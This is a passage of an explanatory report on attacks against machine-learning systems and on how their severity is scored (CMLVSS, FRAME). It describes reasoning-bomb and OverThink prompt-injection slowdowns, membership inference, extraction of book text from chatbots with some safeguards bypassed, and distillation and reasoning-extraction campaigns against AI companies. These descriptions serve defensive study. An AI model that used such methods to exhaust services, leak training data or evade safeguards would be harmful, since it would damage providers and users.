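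Suppose the malware company's analysts can check 500 alerts a day. The classifier normally raises 220, of which 20 are real. An attacker submits 10,000 harmless files altered to look malicious, and the queue grows to 10,220. Analysts who pick alerts at random will find about one of the 20 real ones. The classifier is as accurate on customers' files as before, so a test on ordinary files would not reveal the attack. Grouping alerts by account or by similarity would help more than retraining.

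### Inputs that take too long

The linear classifier does the same arithmetic for every file, so no input can slow it down. The step that prepares the features is more vulnerable to slowdown, particularly if it runs each app to record its behaviour. Many neural networks can also be slowed down, because the amount of computation they do varies with the input.

In 2021, researchers demonstrated *sponge examples*, which are inputs crafted to consume as much time and energy as possible. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), they slowed language models by about 30 times when the attacker had full access. In a commercial translation service, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports this increase as up to 6,000 times, a ratio that is high largely because the original response time was so short.

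The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes a different attack on image models. Some hardware saves work by skipping zeros in a network's internal calculations, and an attacker can craft images that leave fewer zeros to skip. Attackers can also poison training data so that a model needs more computation to run, a technique the catalogue does not include.

**Reasoning models.** These language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps depends on the question. The cost of a request is roughly

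*C* ≈ κ(*L*_in + *L*_reason + *L*_out)

where κ is the cost per token and the three lengths count the tokens in the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. An attacker wants a short prompt that causes very long reasoning.

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such prompts in natural language. Ten target models produced an average of 18,759 tokens in response to these prompts, six to seven times as many as for ordinary requests. Filters that examined both the prompt and the beginning of the response caught 1.6% of the prompts.

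They then simulated a server that handles one request at a time and limits responses to about 32,000 tokens. When one request in ten was malicious, those requests took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server completed 4.28 honest requests a minute instead of 8.52. The simulation somewhat exaggerates the damage. Malicious requests replaced honest ones, so even harmless replacements would have cut the honest total by a tenth. The honest requests were also short factual questions, so the contrast is larger than it would be for customers with difficult problems. Limiting responses to about 4,000 tokens reduced the loss from 49.8% to 28.5%, but would also cut off some honest answers.

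Limiting the number of requests doesn't solve the problem either. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent their own servers ten crafted prompts a minute, a rate commercial services commonly allow. Throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal, and in some tests the service failed. On one server, each prompt took about four minutes to process, so roughly 40 minutes of work arrived every minute. That server had only four consumer graphics cards, and on commercial services the researchers measured long responses rather than outages. The results therefore don't show how many requests it would take to overwhelm a large provider.

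The best defence tested gives each request a fixed quota of tokens, then moves it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against a single attacker. It also slowed legitimate requests that needed long answers, and several attackers acting together could still clog the queue.

These attacks transferred between models less well than evasion attacks did. Prompts crafted for one version of Llama mostly failed on other versions. They worked much better on models fine-tuned on the same data, even across model families, which suggests that the shared fine-tuning introduced the weakness.

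An attacker may not need to send any requests. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted time-consuming problems in material that an application retrieves, such as web pages, which is a form of prompt injection. Reasoning tokens rose 13-fold, 46-fold and 12-fold on three sets of questions. The answers remained correct, so a user would notice little except a delay. Kumar and colleagues also tried the *ReasoningBomb* attack on o1, an older OpenAI model, and measured only a 1.12-fold increase. Slowdowns evidently depend heavily on the model and the setting, so results from one test are a poor guide to results in another.

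Planted problems of this kind fit the adapted ontology badly. An honest user sends the request, so the attacker needs no query access. Bitton and colleagues define model denial of service as eventually denying the service to others, but here the service may stay available while the owner's bill multiplies. An analyst should therefore add cost to the list of impacts.

### An honest mistake or an attack?

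Suppose an honest developer writes a backup program that encrypts files, and the classifier labels it ransomware. The developer changes the code and resubmits it until the warning disappears. A ransomware author does the same with real ransomware. In both cases, the company logs one account submitting a series of similar files whose scores move towards "benign".

Bitton and colleagues' attack-graph rule for decision-based evasion has five conditions: the model exists, it is vulnerable to evasion, the person can query it, the person knows what task it performs, and the person is malicious. The honest developer meets the first four, so only malice separates that developer from an attacker. The analyst has to enter malice as a fact because the software can't infer it from a log. Vassilev and colleagues likewise define integrity and availability attacks as "deliberate interference" and exclude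 failures, such as inaccuracy, that occur without an adversary.

It is therefore an error when the classifier mislabels an unusual file sent in good faith, even if an attacker could have sent the same file. The backup program would count as part of an attack if someone submitted it 10,000 times to fill the alert queue.

Bitton and colleagues describe evasion as using a crafted input, so malice towards the victim isn't quite enough to make a wrong verdict a case of evasion. A criminal who has never heard of the company might write an unusual program that its classifier happens to miss. Nobody crafted that file to fool the model, so the miss is better classed as an ordinary error, perhaps caused by concept drift. The analyst would need to know whether the program's author meant to fool the classifier, which is even harder to infer from a log than whether the author is a criminal.

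Slow requests are just as ambiguous, since they may come from an attack or from ordinary input. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that reasoning models can produce far too much reasoning even for simple questions. In image models, *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) links uniform surfaces to the internal activity that sponge examples increase. An ordinary photograph may contain such surfaces.

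Software that detects crafted inputs wouldn't reliably identify attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers bypassed ten detection methods, and another that found detection as difficult as building a model that resists the attack. Even a perfect detector would show only that someone had crafted the input, not whether that person was an attacker or one of the company's own testers.

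The company should record the wrong verdict or the delay as an observation, and put any suspicion of intent in a separate field with the evidence for it. The repair may be the same whether or not the failure was intended, but intent changes how often it is likely to recur. If one ordinary file in 10,000 contains a combination of features that the classifier gets wrong, the company may reasonably decide not to fix the error, but an attacker who discovers the combination can put it in every file.

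## Leaked training data and copied models

An attacker can harm the malware company by learning something the company meant to keep private, even when its classifier gives every customer the right verdict. Bitton and colleagues list four such threats, which differ in what the attacker learns.

| Threat | What the attacker learns | At the malware company |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular record was in the training set | A malware author discovers that the company already holds an unreleased program |
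| Property inference | A general fact about the training set | A rival learns that hardly any of the files came from banks |
| Data reconstruction | Some of the records themselves | An outsider recovers part of a customer's private file |
| Model extraction | The model, or a close imitation | A rival sells a scanner that gives nearly the same verdicts |

Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker already has the record. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part amounts to knowing the diagnosis.

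### Testing for membership

Models usually make smaller errors on records they trained on than on new ones. The simplest test of whether a model trained on a file is therefore to measure its error on that file and guess that it did if the error is below the average for the training data. This test misjudges easy files, because any decent classifier will recognise a famous ransomware program whether or not it trained on that exact file.

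*Shadow training* gives the attacker practice on models whose training data they know:

1. The attacker collects files similar to the company's and splits them at random into two halves.
2. They train a *shadow model*, an imitation of the company's classifier, on one half. Those files are its members, and the other half are non-members.
3. They submit both halves to the shadow model and record the scores.
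4. They repeat this with other random splits, then train a second classifier to tell members from non-members by their scores.
5. They submit the file they are curious about to the company's classifier and give the resulting scores to the second classifier.

A later method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), needs fewer shadow models and handles easy files better because it judges each file separately. The attacker compares shadow models that trained on file *x* with others that did not, and fits a bell curve to the scores from each group. If the company's classifier gives *x* the score *s*, the attacker computes

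Λ = *p*(*s* | *x* was in the training set) / *p*(*s* | *x* was not)

Suppose the scores average 6 with the file and 4 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A score of 5.5 gives Λ ≈ 2.7, so that score is 2.7 times as likely if the file was in the training set as if it was not. For the famous ransomware, the two score distributions would almost coincide and Λ would stay near 1.

According to the catalogue, shadow training requires the model's scores and partial access to, or knowledge of, the training data. Vassilev and colleagues also describe membership attacks that use only verdicts, so the company can't rule out the threat by hiding the scores.

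### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 files, of which 100, or 1%, were in the training set. The attack flags 20% of the members (20 files) and 10% of the non-members (990 files). Of the 1,010 flagged files, about 2% were in the training set.

The flag still doubles the odds that a file is a member, from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99. If half of the files had been members, the same attack would have been right 67% of the time. A malware author with one program and good reason to suspect that the company has it therefore learns more from a flag than someone searching a large collection, for whom false alarms matter most. At the original odds, an attack that flagged only 5% of members but one non-member in 10,000 would be right about five times in six.

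In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 shadow models to run LiRA, a membership inference attack, on language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. For models trained with a single pass through a training set of the usual size, AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model.

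In one of these tests, 713 of the 1,000 files that LiRA rated most likely to be members were members. But about half of all the candidates were members. If only 1% had been members and the error rates were the same, about 2.4% of the files LiRA flagged would have been members.

Some earlier papers reported that membership tests on large language models reached an AUC of about 0.8. As Hayes and colleagues point out, those papers took their non-members from text written after the model was trained, so the tests may have detected the date of a text rather than its membership. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) attributes the weak results of fairer tests to enormous datasets, training that uses most text about once, and an unclear boundary between members and non-members. For example, a news report that dozens of sites have reprinted with small changes is neither clearly in the training set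 nor clearly outside it.

This is less reassuring if the malware company trains on fewer records and passes over them repeatedly. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

### From properties to whole records

Attackers can also use shadow models for property inference. A rival who wants to know how much of the company's training data comes from banks could train one group of models on datasets with 2% bank files and another on datasets with 20%. The rival sends all of them the same queries and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their answers. The rival then sends those queries to the company's model and runs the classifier on its answers. Vassilev and colleagues report that the attack becomes more accurate if the attacker can also plant training records that have the property.

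Reconstruction is harder, and some techniques under that name recover less than it suggests. One of them fills in a missing feature of a record that the attacker mostly knows, by choosing the value *a* that maximises

*P*(*a*) · *P*(model's output | *a*, known features)

Suppose the attacker knows everything about a customer's file except whether it contacts a certain server, and knows that the classifier called it malicious. Only 10% of similar files contact the server, but the classifier flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. This means 9% of similar files contact the server and are flagged (0.10 × 0.90), while 4.5% are flagged but don't contact it (0.90 × 0.05). The attacker therefore guesses that the file contacts the server, and has a 67% chance of being right. However, the attacker would make the same guess about a file that the company had never seen, so the guess relies on a general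 pattern in malware and isn't necessarily the result of a leak from the training set.

Another technique starts with a random input and uses gradients to adjust it until the model assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. Vassilev and colleagues note that this produces a typical member of the class rather than an actual training record. If each class is one person's face, the result may be recognisable, but for the class "malicious" it would be a blend of thousands of programs and would expose none of them.

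A third technique requires only query access. The attacker submits their own files, trains a network to predict a file's features from the model's scores, and applies it to the scores the model gave somebody else's file.

### Text that language models repeat

Language models can leak whole records because they sometimes *memorise* passages, storing them in their parameters closely enough to reproduce them. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists conditions that make this more likely or easier to detect: rare or duplicated text, larger models and longer prompts. GPT-2, an early model, reproduced people's contact details.

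The standard test takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with the exact remaining 50. The result depends heavily on how the tester counts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) tested Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it reproduced 7.24% of the passages. A method that calculates the probability of each true continuation, and so also counts passages the model might produce only after several attempts, gave 20.91%.

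*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, and warns that a failed extraction doesn't prove that a passage is absent. A successful membership test doesn't mean that an attacker can extract the record. Of the 713 training records that Hayes and colleagues correctly identified as members, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

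Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book the researchers recovered almost word for word.

| Model | Share recovered | Did they have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
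| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The experiments used different settings for each model, so the figures don't rank the models by risk. They also mostly used books that another model was known to have memorised, and most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A bestseller presumably appears many times in the training data, in whole or in quotations, while a customer's private document may appear only once. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* cites evidence that word-for-word memorisation takes substantial repetition, so private records are probably much less likely to be extracted than Harry Potter, unless the pipeline stores many copies of them.

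### Copying a model through its answers

A simple model is easy to copy exactly. The linear classifier from the discussion of evasion adds up 100 weighted features. If an attacker could see the total and submit a file with one feature set to 1 and the rest to 0, the total would equal that feature's weight. A hundred such queries, one for each feature, would reveal the whole model.

Neural network weights are harder to extract. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have shown that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive. Attackers usually build an approximation instead. They submit many files, train their own model using the verdicts as labels, and then submit more files, chosen from those the copy classifies with the least confidence.

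How closely a copied model must match the original depends on the copy's purpose. A rival who wants to sell the copy needs correct verdicts and would prefer it without the original's mistakes, but a malware author who wants to practise evasion on it needs it to reproduce those mistakes as well.

An attacker may also combine queries with other evidence. Researchers have recovered simple networks from electromagnetic signals emitted by the hardware running them. Others have extracted one layer of commercial language models using only queries.

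### The same threats through an ordinary breach

An intruder with a stolen password can look up a file in the data lake, count the bank files, copy the feature store and download the model from its repository, all without shadow models. Bitton and colleagues include this route as technique AT21, under the same four threats as the inference attacks. This is an advantage of starting from threats, because a machine-learning team that began with published algorithms would probably test the model's answers and overlook the database, while a network team might do the opposite.

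The breaches at Mercor and Fireworks were of the ordinary kind. A breach also gives the attacker complete records instead of probabilities, so for most companies it is likely to be the more serious route to the training data. Defences against one route often do nothing about the other:

| Defence | Inference through queries | Copied training data | Copied model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query limits | Slow it down | No effect | No effect, since the thief can query the copy freely |
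| Hiding scores | Makes it harder | No effect | No effect, since the thief can compute the scores |
| Differential privacy | Limits what the attacker learns about any one record | No effect | Still limits what the thief learns about any one record, but they have the model |
| Encrypted storage | No effect | Works until the thief gets the key | Works until the thief gets the key |

*Differential privacy* adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. Formally, for training sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results, the training algorithm *A* must satisfy

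Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A membership attack can then flag members at most e^ε times as often as non-members. With ε = 0.69, the limit is a factor of two, as in the base-rate example. More noise gives a smaller ε but usually a less accurate model, so owners often accept a weak guarantee. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a factor of more than 300 million, although the actual leakage may be far smaller. Vassilev and colleagues add that differential privacy doesn't prevent model extraction and has failed to stop property inference in several studies.

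A thief who takes only the model file can also extract information about the training data, using the stronger inference attacks that need the model's parameters. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court held that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy, though the ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. The malware company should therefore protect a model trained on private files as carefully as the files themselves.

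### Copying on an industrial scale

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but a competitor can use the same method for model extraction. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. It also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

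These totals average roughly 700 exchanges per account, which might never trigger a per-account limit. Anthropic instead looked for repetitive prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the accusation, and TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three laboratories had responded publicly.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI later made a broader accusation in a joint advisory from September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out months before GPT-5, so the claim can be true only of later versions.

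In the same month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract *protected reasoning*, the intermediate steps that its models record but don't show to users. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning in its replies, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

Both companies report that their defences have improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test in which attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The test doesn't cover ordinary answers, which a rival can still collect and train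 on. However, OpenAI found that models trained on the exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries. O'Shei objects that customers pay for these reasoning tokens and need to read them to notice when an automated agent is going wrong.

### Is it theft to train on answers you paid for?

Suppose a rival buys an ordinary subscription to the malware company's service, submits a million files and trains a competing classifier on the verdicts. One argument against calling this theft is that the company sold the rival every verdict it used. That argument is stronger than pointing out that the company still has its model, which would also be true if an intruder had copied the model file.

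In the ontology, a rival that copies a model poses the same threat whether or not it paid for its queries. Bitton and colleagues count creating a substitute that behaves very similarly to the original as model extraction, and the company loses the same sales either way. But they also define an attack technique as something that violates the system's security policy. For a paying customer, that policy consists mainly of the terms of service, so whether the same million queries count as an attack may depend on the contract.

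The rival has breached the terms if they forbid training competing models. If they allow it, the company's problem is commercial, because the rival has done nothing wrong. The malware company may be in the same position as the rival if it takes its labels from other firms' antivirus products.

Using a false identity makes copying a model worse, because the customer then lacks permission even to query it. Anthropic described the February campaigns as violations of its terms and regional restrictions, but called distillation itself a legitimate method. The word "theft" fits best when someone obtains what the owner deliberately withheld, such as the model file or protected reasoning.

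A rival could avoid the terms by buying other customers' conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as hard to stop. The buyer submits no queries and may never have agreed to the terms, although the seller may have broken a contract. Bitton and colleagues list access to predictions as a capability, which covers such a buyer, but their extraction technique requires query access, so an analyst has to add this case. The malware company could start by stating in its contracts whether customers may resell the verdicts they receive.

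## Scoring the severity of attacks

The malware company can't defend against all 21 techniques at once, so it has to prioritize them. For flaws in ordinary software, security staff often begin with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity out of 10. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that an analyst chooses a level for each of several factors, such as how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and how badly it damages confidentiality. Each level has a fixed number, and an equation combines the numbers into a score.

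Spring and colleagues used CVSS to score CERT/CC's note about neural networks' vulnerability to crafted inputs. Even when they assumed no loss of confidentiality, the score was the maximum, 10.0. A company with twenty neural networks would therefore score all of them 10.0 and could not use the scores to decide which to protect first. Spring and colleagues suspected that the problem was with CVSS, which critics say is also poorly suited to robots and medical devices.

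### From comparisons to weights

Bitton and colleagues kept the ten-point scale but changed its inputs. Their score, CMLVSS, rates an attack technique higher the more harm it does and the better it performs, and lower the more access and knowledge it requires and the stronger the pipeline's defences against it.

Bitton and colleagues weighted the attributes using the *analytic hierarchy process*, which calculates weights from experts' comparisons of two attributes at a time. People make such comparisons more accurately than they rank a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly. The 26 attributes with reported weights would make 325 pairs. The process reduces this number by arranging attributes in a tree, and experts compare only those in the same group. With groups of 11 kinds of access, 8 kinds of knowledge, 3 goals and 4 types of pipeline, 92 pairs remain, plus a few comparisons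 between groups. In a typical comparison, experts judge whether surrogate data or control of a sensor is harder for an attacker to obtain, and by how much on a nine-level scale.

Suppose an expert compares three kinds of harm to the malware company. The expert judges tampering 3 times as important as information disclosure and 5 times as important as denial of service, and disclosure twice as important as denial of service.

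| | Tampering | Disclosure | Denial of service | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Disclosure | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Denial of service | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of a row's three judgements multiplied together. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.80, gives the weights.

The judgements don't quite fit together. If tampering matters 3 times as much as disclosure, and disclosure twice as much as denial of service, tampering should matter 6 times as much as denial of service, not 5. The *consistency ratio* measures such mismatches. Multiplying the table of judgements by the weights, then dividing each result by its own weight, gives about 3.004 in each row. Perfectly consistent judgements would give exactly *n*, the number of criteria, which is 3 here. With λ for the average of those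 results,

consistency index = (λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1) ≈ 0.0018

Random judgements on three criteria have an average index of about 0.58, so the ratio is 0.0018 / 0.58 ≈ 0.003, far below the usual limit of 0.1. If the expert had called denial of service twice as important as disclosure, the ratio would be 0.14, because the other two judgements imply the opposite. Bitton and colleagues asked experts whose ratio exceeded 0.1 to revise their answers.

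### The experts' weights and scores

Bitton and colleagues measured agreement among their eight experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They found a W of 0.75 and count anything above 0.6 as strong agreement. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.71 between pairs of experts' rankings.

The experts considered the deployed model's file the hardest thing to obtain. Its weight was 0.144, compared with 0.004 for surrogate data. The weights for access total 0.39 and those for knowledge total 0.10, so the access and knowledge an attacker needs make up about half of the total weight.

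| Attacker's goal | Weight | Type of pipeline | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information disclosure | 0.081 | With A/B testing | 0.095 |
| Tampering | 0.066 | With feature extraction | 0.075 |
| Denial of service | 0.024 | With data validation | 0.055 |
| | | Naive | 0.013 |

These are general weights, and the order of the goals doesn't suit every company. The owner of a classifier trained on public malware samples would probably put tampering first.

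The next table gives the main scores that resulted.

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying a model through queries | 8.0 |
| Evasion using verdicts alone | 7.9 |
| Membership or property inference with shadow models | 7.7 |
| Evasion using the model's scores | 7.6 |
| Evasion using a surrogate trained on the target's own data | 7.6 |
| Evasion using a surrogate trained on similar data | 7.1 |
| Stealing training data or the model in an ordinary breach | 7.0 |
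| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
| Indiscriminate poisoning using a surrogate | 6.8 |
| Targeted poisoning using a surrogate | 6.3 |
| White-box poisoning | 5.6 |

White-box evasion scores one point lower than evasion using verdicts alone. Both have the same goal, and they differ mainly in that white-box evasion requires perfect knowledge, which has a weight of 0.104. A weight of 0.1 therefore seems to correspond to about one point.

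CMLVSS gives evasion using the model's scores a lower rating than evasion using verdicts alone, although scores help the attacker more, and it does so because it treats the need for scores as an obstacle. That makes sense when the attacker is choosing among unknown targets, but the rating is too low if the malware company already shows every customer its scores.

The preprint's text and table disagree about evasion with a surrogate. The text lists the version that uses similar data among the most severe attacks because it requires so little of the attacker, but the table scores it 7.1, below the 7.6 for the version that uses the target's own training data. The weights support the text. Knowledge of the training data and knowledge of the raw data have weights of 0.022 and 0.025, while access to surrogate data has a weight of 0.004, so the version with similar data should score about 0.4 points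 higher, not 0.5 lower. The two scores may be swapped in the table. Analysts who want to use either score should check it in the 2023 article by Bitton and colleagues.

### Why poisoning comes last

The need to write to the training set explains only part of poisoning's low scores, judging by the weights that Bitton and colleagues report. Access to raw data, training data and labels has a combined weight of 0.100. If an attacker already had all three, targeted poisoning with a surrogate would rise by about one point, from 6.3 to 7.3, and would still rank below most kinds of evasion. The rest of the gap probably comes from the extra knowledge that poisoning requires and from its performance, which they rate as low, while they rate evasion using verdicts alone as medium.

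These scores look too low where training data come from the public, because Carlini and colleagues found that attackers can get write access cheaply, and Souly and colleagues found that small amounts of poisoned data can be enough for an attack. The malware company should therefore assume that attackers have write access and treat 7.3 as a minimum.

The ranking of the poisoning techniques also looks wrong for this company. Indiscriminate poisoning with a surrogate scores higher than the targeted kind, 6.8 against 6.3, and the table lists its effects as denial of service and tampering. But a model that misjudges files in general would probably fail the company's tests, while a model with a backdoor can pass them.

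### What agreement leaves open

Kendall's W measures how far the experts agree with each other, and the consistency ratio measures how consistent each expert's own answers are, but neither measures whether the answers are right. An expert could be perfectly consistent and still get every answer wrong, and eight people who have read the same papers may share the same mistakes. The experts also had little experience to check their answers against. *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners published in 2023, reported that little is known about attacks on machine-learning systems outside research.

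Eight experts are also few when the weights are close. Disclosure outweighs tampering by 0.015, so the averages would have been equal if a single expert had moved 0.06 of weight from disclosure to tampering.

More fundamentally, a weighted average can't represent a strict requirement. Suppose the malware company stops returning scores and gives customers only verdicts. Customers can no longer use the real model's scores for evasion, but the severity of that attack stays at 7.6, above the 7.0 for stealing the model in a breach. A company that worked down the list would spend money defending against an attack that nobody could carry out. The analyst therefore has to remove impossible attacks before comparing scores, a job that attack graphs can automate.

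Severity scores also go out of date. The experts answered by 2021, before there was evidence that attackers could cheaply poison web-scale datasets. Their highest score, for copying a model through queries, has held up better, given the distillation campaigns AI companies reported in 2026.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores attacks without a panel. For each step of an attack on a language-model system, the analyst finds a comparable software flaw with a public CVSS score, then reuses the part of that score that describes how easy the flaw is to exploit. The harm rating is separate and depends on the attacker's goal. Others can check and update these estimates, but the scores depend heavily on which flaw the analyst chooses. Planting correctly labelled files in a training set, for example, has no obvious equivalent among software flaws.

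### FRAME: scores for a particular system

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, replaced the weighted average with multiplication. Asaf Shabtai also helped to create CMLVSS. FRAME rates attacks on one system by one chosen adversary, such as a customer or an employee, in four steps:

1. The system's owner answers 33 questions about the system, the adversary and the harm that different failures would cause. ChatGPT first rewords the questions to suit the system.
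2. FRAME multiplies the answers that bear on each attack, such as how easily the adversary can alter training data, to get its feasibility. It then takes logarithms and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.
3. It estimates the attack's success rate from published experiments, preferring those on similar systems.
4. It multiplies feasibility, success rate and impact, and converts the result to a ten-point scale.

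For an attack that works only digitally, the score is

*S* = 10 · *F* · *R* · *I*

where *F* is the rescaled feasibility, *R* the success rate and *I* the impact. If the adversary can also attack physically, for example by placing an object in front of a camera, FRAME combines the two likelihoods as 1 − (1 − *F*₁*R*₁)(1 − *F*₂*R*₂).

Further rules give impossible attacks a severity of 0. If a system returns only verdicts, every attack that needs the model's output scores gets 0. White-box attacks get 0 unless the adversary has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings. These rules solve the problem of strict requirements, as long as the owner's answers are right.

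**An error in the impact formula.** Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the number and severity of the harms an attack causes, but they print

*I* = ∏ (1 − *s*ᵢ)

where *s*ᵢ is the severity of each harm from 0 to 1. With this formula, a single harm of severity 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1, while a mild one of 0.2 gives 0.8. The formula is probably missing a "1 −" at the start:

*I* = 1 − ∏ (1 − *s*ᵢ)

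The corrected formula gives 0.9 and 0.2. For an attack on the malware company with a feasibility of 0.9, a success rate of 0.8 and a harm severity of 0.9, the corrected score is 6.5, whereas the printed formula would give 0.7. The mistake is probably only in the paper, because the attacks that owners considered most serious generally received the highest scores. Anyone who implements the method from the paper would need to correct the formula.

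After taking the logarithm of each attack's feasibility, FRAME rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1, however hard it is, and the least feasible gets 0, even though it is possible. Suppose three attacks have raw feasibilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. Their rescaled values are 1, 0.5 and 0. If the company makes all three attacks ten times harder, the raw values fall to 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005, but the rescaled values stay the same. FRAME can therefore rank the attacks on one system, but it can't reliably show whether that system is safer than another or than it was last year.

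### Six systems and three experts

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six deployed systems. The table shows the top attack for each, the highest-ranked poisoning attack among the top five, and the experts' rating of the ranking's overall accuracy.

| System | Top attack and score | Highest poisoning attack | Accuracy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | Evasion using verdicts, 5.984 | None in the top five | 9/10 |
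| Malware detection in email | Evasion using verdicts, 7.48 | None in the top five | 9/10 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Backdoor with correct labels, 7.0 | First, 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Ranking of product images | Evasion using verdicts, 7.48 | Third, 4.694 | 8/10 |
| Aiming of satellite beams | Evasion using verdicts, 7.389 | Second, 6.41 | 10/10 |
| Relevance of products to searches | Evasion using verdicts, 5.984 | Third, 3.655 | 8/10 |

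Evasion that uses the model's verdicts ranks first in five systems, which agrees well with its CMLVSS score of 7.9. The rank of poisoning varies much more. It ranks first for the mobile network, where infected phones supply data that the system may later train on, so a single low score for poisoning would mislead that network's operator.

FRAME has its own bias against poisoning, though. Its poisoning attacks generally depend on more conditions than its evasion attacks, and because FRAME multiplies the conditions' answers, each additional answer below 1 lowers the raw feasibility. If every answer were 0.8, five conditions would give a raw feasibility of 0.33 and nine would give 0.13. The email system may be an example. ChatGPT's description of one evasion attack on it suggests that retraining might include emails the attacker submitted. This would also let the attacker poison the model, but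 no poisoning attack ranked in the top five.

The average accuracy rating was 9/10, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. Three experts read FRAME's output, discussed it and filled in one questionnaire together. People agree more easily with a plausible ranking if they see it before making their own, and a joint answer hides any disagreement. It would have been a much better test to have the experts rank the attacks separately before they saw FRAME's list.

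The systems' developers and researchers also agreed with the top threats FRAME listed, but they had supplied the answers it used. Someone who has just rated wrong outputs as the most serious harm is likely to approve of a list headed by attacks that cause wrong outputs.

The success rates also have weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT to extract them from papers in leading journals and conferences. When they checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand, the average accuracy was 80%. Papers also tend to report attacks that worked, usually in a laboratory. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%, and only 4% of the recorded attacks target availability. An estimate for inputs that slow down a malware scanner may therefore rest on a few experiments with image models.

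The experts also noticed that the questionnaire has no question about how many queries an attacker can make, although monitoring may catch an attack that needs thousands. The malware company could add this question itself.

### Recalculating after a defence

A company also wants to know how much a defence would help. Shapira and colleagues estimated this for *adversarial retraining*, which means training the model on crafted inputs. They multiplied the score of each attack that retraining is known to weaken by the attack's success rate after retraining. In the review-scoring system, a 30% success rate cut the score for evasion using verdicts from 5.984 to 1.795, and the score for evasion with a surrogate from 5.593 to 1.678. Both attacks then scored below two that slow the system down (2.849 and 2.737) and one that copies the model (2.682).

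This calculation counts success twice, because the old score already includes the success rate before retraining. The new rate should replace the old one:

*S*_new = *S*_old · *R*_new / *R*_old

If evasion using verdicts had succeeded 80% of the time before retraining, its new score would be 5.984 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 2.24. The published score of 1.795 is correct only if the attack had always succeeded before retraining.

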